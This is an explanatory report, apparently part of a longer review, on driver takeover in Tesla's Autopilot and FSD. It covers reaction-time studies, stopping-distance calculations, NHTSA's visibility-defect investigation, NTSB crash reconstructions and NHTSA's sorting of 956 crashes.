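Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies of automation at Level 2 or above in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019). The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from about 0.7 to 20 seconds. Drivers reacted faster in urgent situations and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. They were slower when holding a device or doing something that needed their eyes. A sound or vibration brought a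 faster response than a purely visual request or no request.

United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, generally gives drivers of Level 3 cars at least ten seconds to respond to a request to take over before the car begins to stop itself, but Tesla drivers have no such guarantee. Drivers who watch the road as Tesla asks should react faster than people in Level 3 experiments who have been reading, but a distracted driver who gets no warning may not react at all. Averages of measured reaction times don't account for drivers who never react.

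Takeover time is also a poor measure of how well the driver then copes. In the openpilot recordings described earlier, many cars got closer to a collision after the driver had taken over.

### Stopping from 70 miles per hour

Suppose a car is travelling at 70 miles per hour (31.3 metres per second) when a stationary lorry comes into view. The distance the car needs to stop is:

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

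Here v is the car's speed, t is the time before the driver brakes, and a is the rate at which the brakes slow the car. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and hard braking of 7 m/s² on a dry road, the car covers 47 metres before the driver brakes and another 70 while braking, or 117 metres in all.

If a lorry comes into view five seconds before the car would reach it, it is 156 metres away, and the driver can stop with about 40 metres to spare. If it comes into view only two seconds before, it is 63 metres away, and the car will still be doing about 62 miles per hour when it hits the lorry.

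The table shows how much more room a slower driver needs.

| Time before the driver brakes | Distance needed to stop | How long the hazard must be visible |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | 117 m | 3.7 seconds |
| 2.7 seconds | 154 m | 4.9 seconds |
| 5 seconds | 226 m | 7.2 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 383 m | 12.2 seconds |

A driver who takes 2.7 seconds to take back control, the average in the pooled studies, can only just stop in time for a hazard that comes into view five seconds ahead. Steering around it may take less distance than stopping, if the next lane is empty.

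NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot examined crashes between 2018 and August 2022 in which the front of a Tesla hit something in its path. For 109 of them, the agency had enough data to work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, two to five seconds in 42, and less than two seconds in eight. At 70 miles per hour or less on a dry road, five seconds is enough for an attentive driver to stop, so most of these drivers probably had time to do so without any warning from the car.

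NHTSA pointed out that a prompt reaction can make even an unavoidable crash less severe. In the two-second example, a driver who braked half a second sooner would hit the lorry at about 52 miles per hour instead of 62.

A driver who relies on the car's warning has less time to react than one who is watching the road, because the software takes time to detect the problem and sound an alert. In the five-second example, the driver must start braking within 2.8 seconds of the lorry appearing. If the alert takes 1.5 seconds, the driver has only 1.3 seconds left to react. An alert one second before impact is too late for a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to reach the brake.

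In thick fog, the timing of an alert may matter less than the car's speed. A driver who can see only 60 metres ahead and takes 1.5 seconds to react cannot stop in time for a stationary car at speeds above about 45 miles per hour. At 70, braking after the stationary car appeared would make the crash less severe but would not prevent it. To avoid the crash, the driver or the software would have to slow down before the stationary car came into view.

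### When FSD's cameras cannot see

On 28 November 2023, a Tesla with FSD engaged killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Fortune (2024) identified the car as a 2021 Model Y and the place as Rimrock, about 100 miles north of Phoenix. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026) that the pedestrian, Johna Story, 71, had got out of her car to help direct traffic after an earlier crash linked to sun glare. It called hers the first known pedestrian death involving FSD. Her daughter sued Tesla and the driver, who have since settled the case.

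Glare is a particular problem for a car that depends on cameras. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when the cameras' visibility is poor and warn the driver. The system can detect thick dust even when the road ahead is empty, so in principle it could warn the driver well before an obstacle comes into view.

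NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, of about 2.4 million Teslas on 17 October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes, including the one in Arizona, in which a Tesla entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. At that stage, NHTSA described the possible defect as a failure of the car's controls to react appropriately to poor visibility.

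NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on 18 March 2026. By then it had linked nine crashes to the problem, with one person killed and one injured. The case had grown to cover 3,203,754 cars, including models from 2025 and 2026. The preliminary evaluation had taken 17 months, more than twice the agency's target.

NHTSA had also narrowed its description of the possible defect. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the agency's engineering analysis, describes a suspected fault in which FSD fails to detect that its view has deteriorated and fails to "warn the driver appropriately". NHTSA is now treating the warning as a safety feature that can be defective, even though Tesla holds the driver responsible at all times.

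NHTSA found that, in the crashes it had reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before the crash. In Tesla's responses, the agency found more crashes in which the software missed the problem or warned too late for the driver to react. In each of those, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency plans to analyse six other recent crashes that may be related.

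Tesla started work on an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the Arizona death to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. The timing suggests that the death, or the duty to report it, prompted the work, although NHTSA does not say so.

The update's benefit is uncertain, even by Tesla's account. Tesla told NHTSA that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time, which does not necessarily mean it would have prevented them. NHTSA has concerns about the system "both as originally deployed and later updated". In March 2026, the agency still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

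The true number of crashes may be higher than nine, which is a small count for 3.2 million cars. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged. The agency believes this may have caused under-reporting for part of the period.

### A yellow message without a chime

In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, so drivers had to see the message on the screen to know that the cameras were performing poorly.

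A quieter alert has a disadvantage even for an attentive driver. The IIHS trial of Autopilot found that a silent message draws drivers' eyes from the road to the screen. A driver heading into low sun or a dust cloud has good reason to keep looking ahead and could miss a yellow message. That driver would still hear a sound, and the pooled takeover studies found that people respond faster to sound than to a purely visual request.

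NHTSA asked Tesla why it had made the change and whether it had tested the effect on drivers' ability to recognise that they needed to step in. Tesla's reasons are not public, but it may have wanted to avoid false alarms. The sun is low every morning and evening, and drivers would learn to ignore a chime that sounded whenever a camera caught it. A quiet message could therefore be sensible for mild glare, but if the car uses the same message for severe glare, drivers can't tell from the message which one it means.

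Tesla must also decide how bad the view has to be before FSD reacts. A low threshold catches more fog but may make the car brake for harmless haze. NHTSA asked for the figures behind this choice, including how often two versions of the software, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", had flagged poor visibility, missed it or raised a false alarm. It also asked what Tesla had changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections and the unnecessary braking they cause, and whether the software missed more real problems as a result.

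For each crash, NHTSA wants to know how many alerts the car produced and whether they were visual, visual with sound, or "non-driver facing". The last category presumably covers problems the software registered but did not show the driver. If Tesla's logs contain many such alerts, the software detected poor visibility more often than drivers could have known.

### Can drivers judge visibility for themselves?

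Tesla could argue that supervising drivers don't need a warning about fog or sun glare, because they are supposed to be watching the road and can see these conditions themselves.

A driver can see fog without knowing how much it impairs the cameras. Someone wearing sunglasses with the visor down may have a good view of the road while the sun is dazzling a camera. If FSD has handled dozens of sunny evenings, the driver has little reason to think this one is different. The car may keep to its lane with no sign that it has lost track of the vehicle in front.

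The car's display shows what the software has detected, so a driver might notice that this vehicle has disappeared from it. But the driver would have to look away from the road in poor visibility to compare it with the display. NHTSA has asked Tesla to recreate what the display would have shown just before each crash.

Better cameras or software could make the warnings less important. In April 2025 Tesla announced "direct photon-counting", a way of using the raw light measurements from the camera's sensor instead of a processed picture. Tesla said this eliminated the loss of performance caused by glare, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the preliminary evaluation. Even if it does, fog and dust are a different problem, because they scatter or block light before it reaches the camera. NHTSA has asked whether photon-counting would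 have helped in each crash, and whether Tesla adjusted the warning thresholds because of it, since software that relies on a better view of the road might warn less often.

Radar passes through fog and dust much better than visible light does. During the preliminary evaluation, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", and the agency has since demanded the related emails, test records and safety assessments. Electrek (2026) took this demand to mean that the investigation was aimed at Tesla's decision to remove radar. NHTSA said the document seemed particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The title alone doesn't establish that Tesla's engineers thought removing radar was dangerous. Radar also might not have prevented the crashes, because carmakers often program radar-equipped cars to ignore some stationary objects at high speed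 to avoid braking unnecessarily.

### Tesla's answers and the state of the investigation

Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer NHTSA's 24 requests. A week before the deadline, the company asked for six more weeks to answer eight of them, and NHTSA agreed the next day, according to the *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The new deadline, 23 September, applied to the requests about driver alerts, false detections, photon-counting, the radar document and the details of each crash. Tesla still had to explain the yellow alert, and how long each step of a handover takes, by the original deadline.

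None of these answers appears to be public as of early December 2026, and NHTSA does not appear to have closed the case or announced a recall. The public may never see the answers in full. In August 2025, during the preliminary evaluation, Tesla asked NHTSA to keep an entire response confidential, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) confirms that no public version of it exists.

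Tesla may have replied even if no reply has been made public. Failing to reply fully and on time could cost the company up to $27,874 a day for each violation, to a maximum of about $139 million. An engineering analysis is the last stage before NHTSA closes a case or presses for a recall. The agency aims to finish this one within 18 months, by September 2027.

Besides its questions about visibility, NHTSA asked Tesla how the position of drivers' hands, and the activities Tesla considers acceptable, affect drivers' ability to intervene. In a 2025 email, NHTSA had also asked whether Tesla still stood by its manuals' instruction that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive at all times.

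### When Autosteer switches off unnoticed

A handover can also happen by accident. An Autopilot driver who turned the wheel hard enough cancelled Autosteer but left the cruise control on. The car held its speed and distance from the vehicle ahead, as before, but nobody was steering.

"Mode confusion" is engineers' term for a driver's mistaken belief about which functions are on. For example, a driver reaching for a bottle on the passenger seat may pull the wheel slightly with the other hand, which switches off Autosteer but leaves cruise control on. If cruise control had switched off too, the driver would probably feel the car slow down. With it still on, the car feels much the same until it starts to drift.

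NHTSA found 55 crashes that fitted this pattern among the 446 it analysed in detail, and another 56 among 510 it reviewed more briefly. In some, the driver turned the wheel hard enough to cancel Autosteer and the car drifted out of its lane. In others, a series of smaller movements changed the car's direction. The car usually left the road without involving another vehicle.

In 43 of the 55 crashes, the driver overrode Autosteer less than five seconds before the crash. There is so little time because a car about 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.7-metre lane has only 0.9 metres of space on each side. At 70 miles per hour on a straight road, a car pointing one degree off course moves sideways at about 0.55 metres per second, so it crosses the line in 1.6 seconds. At three degrees, it takes about half a second.

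NHTSA could not tell what the drivers had intended, so it wrote only that they "may have" switched Autosteer off inadvertently or unknowingly. Some may have meant to take over and then steered badly. The agency attributed the crashes mainly to drivers' disengagement from driving, combined with the design of Autopilot. The design let a careless arm movement switch off Autosteer and create an emergency, though an attentive driver would have had a chance to correct the car's drift.

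Several design changes can make this kind of confusion less likely. Tesla's 2023 recall added single-pull activation, which starts Autosteer and cruise control together, so that drivers are less likely to start one and think they have both. A car could also switch both off together, although it would then slow down unexpectedly whenever a driver made a small steering correction. Or it could resume automated steering once the driver relaxed their grip.

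NHTSA's figures come from crashes before the recall, but drivers can still confuse the two functions. Someone used to an older Tesla might borrow or rent a new one without an FSD subscription, switch on the cruise control, and expect the car to stay in its lane.

### Sharing the wheel

When NHTSA tested Level 2 systems from Tesla's rivals, lane-centring paused while the driver steered and then resumed automatically. Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then switched Autosteer off. NHTSA thought Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving, since anyone who made a small correction, for example to give a cyclist more room, had to overcome the resistance and then switch Autosteer back on.

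Engineers distinguish between traded control, in which either the driver or the automation steers at any moment, and shared control, in which both apply force to the wheel at once. Autopilot and the rival systems that NHTSA described use traded control, but the rival systems resume steering automatically after the driver takes over. Under shared control, the driver can feel through the wheel which way the automation is steering, and can push against it without switching it off.

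*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared shared and traded control in a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology. The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, wore virtual-reality headsets and held a motorised steering wheel. They travelled along a two-lane country road at a fixed 50 km/h, overtaking slower vehicles with oncoming traffic in the other lane. They could steer but had no control over the pedals.

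The difference between the two designs can be written as a sum of the forces turning the wheel:

total torque = driver's torque + s × automation's torque

With shared control, s was always 1. With traded control, s fell to 0 when the driver's torque exceeded 0.2 newton metres, a very light touch. It began to rise again only after the driver's torque stayed below that level for more than a second.

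Each participant made four trips with each design. On every trip the software failed once without warning and steered towards a motorcyclist, as though it had not detected them. The car would hit the motorcyclist unless the participant intervened.

With shared control, participants responded significantly sooner to the failure and used less peak force. The car was also more seconds away from a collision at the closest point. The difference in reaction time was large, at about 1.3 standard deviations, but the difference in closest approach was only about a third of a standard deviation. George and colleagues had also expected the driver and automation to steer against each other less with shared control, but they found no significant difference. The ride was not measurably smoother either.

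A plausible explanation for the faster reactions is that drivers sharing control were already steering, so they felt the wheel start to move the wrong way and had their hands in position to resist. But some of the difference in reaction time may come from how George and colleagues defined a response. They counted one under shared control when the driver's force began to conflict with the automation's, and under traded control when the driver gained control of the steering. The distance from a collision does not depend on these definitions, and it also favoured shared control, though less strongly.

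The experiment is a poor test of complacency. Participants knew that the software might cause a collision, experienced a failure on every automated trip, and drove for only about 14 minutes in the main trials. Drivers who have gone a year without a failure may hold the wheel less firmly and respond much later with either design. George and colleagues treat their results as preliminary and say that neither design represents the state of the art. Unlike Autopilot, the traded version started steering again by itself.

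Participants' comments suggest why the feel of the wheel matters. They felt less in control when the wheel resisted their steering, while gentle guidance in the direction they wanted to go helped. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, participants who reacted more slowly to the failures tended to give higher ratings for having "sufficient control" over the car.

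## Fatal crashes reconstructed by the National Transportation Safety Board

NTSB investigators reconstruct a crash from the car's own recordings, phone records, interviews and measurements of the road. They finish with a "probable cause", a short statement that can name several people, companies and agencies. The NTSB does not assign blame or decide legal liability, and US law bars its reports as evidence in civil lawsuits for damages.

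### Williston, Florida, May 2016

On a clear Saturday afternoon, a 40-year-old man was driving a 2015 Model S along US Highway 27A, which has two lanes in each direction and a wide median. Side roads and driveways open directly onto it, so traffic can cross. An oncoming lorry turned left in front of him. The car hit the side of the trailer at 74 mph, in a 65 mph zone, and passed underneath. The impact sheared off the roof and killed him.

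Autopilot, collision warning and automatic emergency braking were all on, but according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), none of them detected the trailer. Tesla had not designed them to recognise crossing traffic. NHTSA surveyed a dozen manufacturers and found that none had designed emergency braking for crossing vehicles in cars up to the 2016 model year.

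The car came over a crest 345 metres before the point of impact, so the two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds. The Tesla driver had less time than that to react because, according to a witness, the lorry began its turn after the car came over the crest. At 74 mph, an attentive driver who brakes after 1.5 seconds needs about 128 metres to stop, or 3.9 seconds' warning. The NTSB concluded that either driver had enough time to prevent the crash, but the Tesla driver neither braked nor steered to avoid it.

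The driver had used Autopilot for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and in that time the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed seven messages telling him to hold the wheel. Six were followed by a chime, but none by the second, louder chime, so he was evidently responding to the reminders and then letting go again. His last action was to raise the cruise speed to 74 mph, 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash.

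That September, Tesla shortened the time a driver could go without touching the wheel. On a road like this one, with no vehicle ahead, the first warning would appear after two minutes at speeds above 45 mph. If adjusting the cruise speed restarted the timer, as it did in Tesla's 2018 software, the new limit would still not have triggered a warning before this driver hit the trailer.

Tesla's manual described Autosteer as "intended for use only on highways and limited-access roads". Elsewhere it specified roads with entry and exit ramps, which US-27A doesn't have. Board member Christopher Hart pointed out that US-27A is arguably a highway and that very few owners read the manual. The car's software treated US-27A as a "preferred" road and would have let the driver set Autopilot to 90 mph.

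The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the lorry driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's "inattention due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It added that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting the car driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla warned against.

The NTSB also wrote that it could not determine the reason for his inattention. Investigators found no alcohol, drugs or fatigue, and no evidence that he was using a phone or computer, although damage made their examination of two devices inconclusive. Over-reliance could still explain why he felt able to stop watching the road, even though what he was doing instead is unknown.

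### Mountain View, California, March 2018

The driver in Mountain View was a 38-year-old software engineer at Apple, commuting in a 2017 Model X on US Highway 101. He was in a carpool lane, next to another that leaves the motorway on the left. Between them is a "gore", a triangle of paved ground marked off by white lines, which widens until it reaches a concrete barrier. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reconstructs the last ten seconds from the car's data:

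| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 to 6 seconds | The car followed another vehicle at about 65 mph, with Autopilot on and the cruise speed set to 75 mph |
| 5.9 seconds | Autosteer turned left into the gore, 171 metres from the barrier; the car detected no turning force from the driver |
| 3.9 seconds | With no vehicle ahead any more, the cruise control began accelerating from 62 mph |
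| 0 seconds | The car hit the barrier's crash cushion at 71 mph |

The car gave no warning in those ten seconds, and the driver neither braked nor steered. The car was 114 metres from the barrier when it began to accelerate. From there, a driver who braked hard after 1.5 seconds could have stopped in about 104 metres, and could have steered away in less.

Investigators could not determine exactly why Autosteer turned. The line on the right of the gore was worn, and Tesla's engineers thought the software had probably lost track of the lane or followed the clearer line on the left. The collision warning and emergency braking did not react to the crash cushion because Tesla, like most manufacturers, had designed them mainly to recognise vehicles.

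The driver knew that Autopilot had trouble here. Four days before the crash, he texted a friend that it "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". The car's data show two earlier incidents, on 27 February and 19 March, in which Autosteer turned left in what appeared to be the same area. Each time, his hands were on the wheel and he corrected the steering within two seconds.

In the laboratory experiments described earlier, people checked software more when its reliability varied. This driver had seen the same failure at this spot, which he passed several times a week, but knowing about it could help him only if he was watching when he got there. A game was open in the foreground on his phone when he crashed, and the phone's data use was consistent with online play. The game had been active during his commute every day that week. The NTSB could not tell whether he was holding the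 phone.

Autopilot had twice reminded the driver to hold the wheel during its last continuous stretch of use, but not in the final 15 minutes. In the last minute, the car detected no turning force from him on the wheel 43% of the time. At that point Tesla allowed up to three minutes without any.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Autopilot's steering error, due to the system's limitations, and the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, probably by the game, and over-reliance on Autopilot. It listed Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor.

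A damaged crash cushion also made the crash deadlier. Another car had crushed it 11 days earlier at more than 75 mph, and that car's driver survived. The highway patrol did not report the damage, and the state transport department had not replaced the cushion. The NTSB concluded that the Tesla driver would most likely have survived if the cushion had been working.

### Delray Beach, Florida, March 2019

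Almost three years after Williston, another Tesla on Autopilot, a 2018 Model 3, drove under the trailer of a lorry crossing a Florida highway. Its 50-year-old driver was on his usual route to work. The lorry came out of a farm's driveway without stopping at the stop sign and crossed in front of him at about 11 mph. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* is the source for this crash's details in the table.

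| | Williston, 2016 | Delray Beach, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Divided highway with side roads and driveways | Divided highway with 34 side roads and driveways in five miles |
| Light | Clear afternoon | Just before dawn, no street lighting |
| Speed limit | 65 mph | 55 mph |
| Car's speed | 74 mph | 69 mph |
| Autosteer last switched on | About 6 minutes before impact | 9.9 seconds before impact |
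| Last sign of the driver | Changed the cruise speed 1 minute 51 seconds before impact | Turning force on the wheel until 7.7 seconds before impact |
| Warning or braking by the car | None | None |
| Braking or steering by the driver | None | None |

Between the two crashes, Tesla tightened its hands-on-wheel warnings twice, after Williston and after Mountain View. The newer car also had eight cameras. But Tesla still let drivers use Autopilot on roads with crossing traffic and judged their attention by the force they applied to the wheel, and the car still did not react to the side of a trailer.

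Stricter reminders to hold the wheel could not have helped in the Delray Beach crash, because the driver had switched Autosteer on less than ten seconds before it. A United Nations body had by then adopted a rule for lane-keeping systems, but it called for a warning only after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel. If Autopilot had been restricted to roads with entry and exit ramps, the driver would have been steering the car himself, though nobody can know whether he would have seen the lorry in time.

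The NTSB again blamed the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention due to over-reliance on Autopilot. It went further than it had after Williston by also citing Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for, and NHTSA's failure to develop a way of checking that manufacturers set such limits, as contributing factors. The NTSB had asked for both measures in 2017.

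The evidence of over-reliance is weaker here than in the other two crashes. The driver was not texting or on a call, he had no alcohol or common drugs of abuse in his system, and his wife described him as vigilant when he used Autopilot. Ten seconds is too short for his attention to have faded from long monitoring. He may have relaxed as soon as the car took over the steering, as the Tesla owners MIT filmed did, but he may also have looked away for some ordinary reason.

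He also had little time to react. A farm security camera recorded another car passing in front of the lorry about four seconds before the crash, and the lorry began to cross only after that. At 69 mph, a driver who brakes after 1.5 seconds needs 3.7 seconds' warning to stop in time. An attentive driver might therefore have hit the trailer too, but at a lower speed. At the 55 mph limit, an attentive driver would have needed 80 metres to stop instead of 114. The NTSB's probable cause does not mention speed, although the Tesla's driver had set the cruise control 14 mph over the limit.

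### What the crashes share

In all three crashes, the car encountered a hazard that neither Autopilot nor the collision-avoidance systems recognised, and the driver did not respond. The NTSB found the same combination in a fourth crash, in Culver City, California, in January 2018, which injured nobody. A Tesla on Autopilot was following a car that changed lanes to avoid a parked fire engine. The Tesla then accelerated and hit the fire engine at 31 mph, about half a second after warning its driver. Victor and colleagues staged a very similar situation on their test track.

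Only in the Williston and Delray Beach crashes was Autopilot clearly being used outside its design domain. The Mountain View crash happened on a motorway, the type of road for which Tesla intended Autosteer. Tesla's on-screen instructions ruled out roads with faded or ambiguous lane markings, but a driver would struggle to apply that rule to a few hundred feet of worn paint on a daily commute. Limiting Autopilot by type of road would have prevented its use in the two Florida crashes but not in Mountain View, where better driver monitoring could have helped more.

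These reports can't show how often over-reliance causes crashes, since the NTSB picked a handful of serious cases to study. They also depend on Tesla for some of their evidence. In Williston, investigators needed Tesla's software to retrieve and interpret the car's data, and the NTSB warned that nobody could verify such data without the manufacturer's help.

### Katy, Texas, June 2026

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a 2025 Model 3 drove straight through a junction at the end of a residential street in Katy, near Houston, and into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman standing in the front room. The driver, a 44-year-old man delivering food, told investigators that the car was on autopilot and that he had "passed out", according to ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026).

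According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged FSD (Supervised), not Autopilot, but overrode it before the crash by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit.

A driver can override a system while it stays on. When Autopilot is active, for example, a driver can press the accelerator to go faster than the system would, and the car slows again once the driver releases the pedal. According to Transport Topics (2026), Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote on X that the driver had overridden self-driving and was still pressing the accelerator after the crash.

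To show over-reliance, investigators need evidence that the driver left the system to do something it could not handle. In Mountain View, the software chose the path and the speed while the driver did nothing. In Katy, the speed resulted from the driver pressing the accelerator. If he pressed it on purpose, he was overriding the system rather than depending on it. Court records described by ABC7 Chicago offer some support for this, since his search history included "Tesla FSD too timid".

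But a fully pressed accelerator does not prove that he meant to press it. He never pressed the brake, and he may have mistaken the accelerator for it or lost consciousness with his foot on the accelerator. Tests found no alcohol or street drugs and no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and he said he had not felt ill that day.

The NTSB had made no finding about the cause of the Texas crash and stated that all aspects of it remained under investigation. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* nevertheless summarised the agency as saying that the driver, not FSD, had caused the crash. One open question is whether a car with cameras facing the house should have responded to the pedal. The victim's family has sued Tesla and the driver, claiming in part that the technology failed to detect the end of the road and stop.

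The driver faces a manslaughter charge. NHTSA has opened its own special crash investigation. As of early December 2026, the NTSB does not appear to have published a probable cause.

A claim that Autopilot was on during a crash may also be wrong. After a fatal Model S crash near Spring, Texas, in 2021, the NTSB (2021) tested a similar car at the scene to see which parts of Autopilot a driver could turn on there.

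### What the NTSB asked for

The NTSB made its main recommendations on partial automation in September 2017, after the Williston crash, and in February 2020, after the Mountain View crash. In 2017 it asked Tesla, Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo to limit the use of these systems and improve driver monitoring. The table gives the ratings in the NTSB's Mountain View report.

| Recommendation | Addressed to | Rating in February 2020 |
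|---|---|---|
| Limit each system to the conditions it was designed for (2017) | Tesla and five other carmakers | Open, unacceptable response (Tesla) |
| Sense the driver's engagement better, and warn when it is lacking (2017) | Tesla and five other carmakers | Open, unacceptable response (Tesla) |
| Develop a way to verify that carmakers limit use (2017) | NHTSA | Open, unacceptable response |
| Make carmakers report crashes, and miles driven with automation on (2017) | NHTSA | Open, unacceptable response |
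| Evaluate whether Autopilot's limits and foreseeable misuse make it unsafe (2020) | NHTSA | New |
| Develop performance standards for driver monitoring (2020) | NHTSA and SAE International | New |
| Require monitoring that meets those standards in all new Level 2 cars (2020) | NHTSA | New |

The NTSB listed both of its requests to Tesla as awaiting a response until February 2020, more than two years after it made them. By then Tesla had changed its warnings, but it still used the steering-wheel check and did not restrict Autopilot by type of road.

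The NTSB argued from the SAE levels that restricting where a system works matters at least as much for Level 2 systems as for highly automated ones, because Level 2 systems have more limitations. A carmaker can object that SAE's division of roles leaves the driver of a Level 2 car to decide when it is appropriate to switch the system on. The car in Williston already had the technology to distinguish between types of road, and on those without a central divider it limited Autopilot to 5 mph above the speed limit.

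Even with better monitoring, carmakers must also decide what the car should do when a driver ignores it. Hart objected to cars that respond by stopping in their lane, because a stationary car on a fast road can cause a serious collision. Tesla's cars still slow to a stop if the driver does not take the wheel.

The NTSB called NHTSA's approach to automated vehicles "misguided" because it relied on waiting for problems to occur. It also said NHTSA, which had closed its 2016 inquiry without finding a defect, had failed to investigate Autopilot thoroughly. NHTSA (2020) replied to the new recommendations in a letter that June. In 2021 it opened the investigation that led to the 2023 recall, which covered much of what the NTSB had asked it to evaluate.

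Later changes have partly met some of the NTSB's other requests. NHTSA's Standing General Order has required manufacturers to report certain crashes since 2021, but not how many miles their customers drive with the systems on. Tesla now monitors FSD drivers mainly by camera, but in 2026, after the two fatal Ford crashes, the NTSB was still asking carmakers for better monitoring.

The NTSB may have revised individual ratings since 2020, but its request to limit use to the roads a system was designed for has become harder to apply to Tesla. Autopilot's manual named those roads, so investigators could compare them with the road where a crash happened. Tesla offers FSD for almost any road, including city streets with crossing traffic, so the same limit would exclude very few roads.

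## What the federal defect investigations found, and whether the recall worked

NHTSA completed two defect investigations of Autopilot while the NTSB was reconstructing individual crashes. It closed the first in January 2017 without identifying a defect. The second led Tesla to recall two million cars in December 2023.

### The 2016 inquiry

NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE16007 on 28 June 2016, seven weeks after the Williston crash. The evaluation covered 43,781 cars. NHTSA's closing report, *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), identified no defect in Autopilot or automatic emergency braking, and no incident in which either had failed to perform as designed.

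Tesla had not designed its emergency braking for crossing traffic, so by that standard the car in Williston had not malfunctioned. NHTSA also tested a Model S and a Mercedes C300 on a track. Both avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to a dummy vehicle crossing its path.

NHTSA considered whether the risk from inattentive drivers could make the design defective. A federal appeals court had ruled in 1975, in a case about General Motors wheels, that a risk from foreseeable misuse can be a safety defect. NHTSA wrote that manufacturers must "design with the inattentive driver in mind", and it ordered Tesla to explain what kinds of misuse the company had considered. Tesla's engineers had foreseen that drivers might stop paying attention, fall asleep or become incapacitated. NHTSA accepted that Tesla's safeguards dealt with any unreasonable risk.

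The agency's analysis of the crashes supported that conclusion. It estimated that the lorry in Williston had been visible for at least seven seconds, and called distraction of that length "uncommon, but foreseeable". Most of the other incidents it reviewed left the driver less than three seconds to react. It regarded cases of mode confusion as isolated events and considered the name "Autopilot" outside the scope of the inquiry.

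NHTSA also calculated that crashes with airbag deployments had become almost 40% less frequent per mile after Tesla installed Autosteer. But the calculation covered all driving, whether or not Autopilot was on, and only about a third of the cars had any mileage from before the installation.

NHTSA wrote that closing the case did not rule out a defect, and that it would keep monitoring driver misuse.

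### What had changed by 2021

The new investigation began on 13 August 2021, according to Teslarati. Teslas on Autopilot had been hitting vehicles at emergency scenes where first responders were working.

Many more people were using Autopilot by then, since Tesla had made it standard equipment in 2019. The investigation eventually covered 2,031,220 cars, 46 times as many as the 2016 investigation. A type of crash that happens once a year among 44,000 cars looks like an isolated accident, but at the same rate two million cars would have about 46 such crashes a year.

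NHTSA also had more evidence, including the crash reports it now received under its Standing General Order. It had been sending specialist teams to individual crashes too, and by June 2026 it had opened nearly 50 such investigations involving Teslas, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026).

In 2016 the agency had looked into whether Autopilot and emergency braking "may not function as designed". When it upgraded the new case to engineering analysis EA22002 in June 2022, it instead described the possible problem as controls too weak to prevent crashes "due to lack of driver engagement". Under this approach, a car that worked as designed could still be defective if the design let the driver stop supervising.

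### Sorting 956 crashes

NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been on during or shortly before the crash. Investigators studied video, data recorders and logs in depth for the 446 crashes from early 2018 to August 2022. For the 510 from the following year, they relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts, with video and logs for only some. The table combines the two sets of results, which NHTSA published in April 2024.

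| Type of crash | In-depth review | Briefer review | Total | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 143 | 68 | 211 | 13 |
| Loss of traction | 53 | 92 | 145 | 0 |
| Inadvertent steering override | 55 | 56 | 111 | 0 |
| Set aside: another vehicle at fault | 83 | 82 | 165 | 4 |
| Set aside: cause unclear | 66 | 65 | 131 | 4 |
| Set aside: unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 31 | 50 | 81 | 7 |
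| Set aside: FSD Beta | 15 | 60 | 75 | 1 |
| Set aside: other | 0 | 37 | 37 | 0 |
| All crashes | 446 | 510 | 956 | 29 |

The top three rows contain the 467 crashes on which NHTSA based its findings. The 13 fatal crashes among them killed 14 people.

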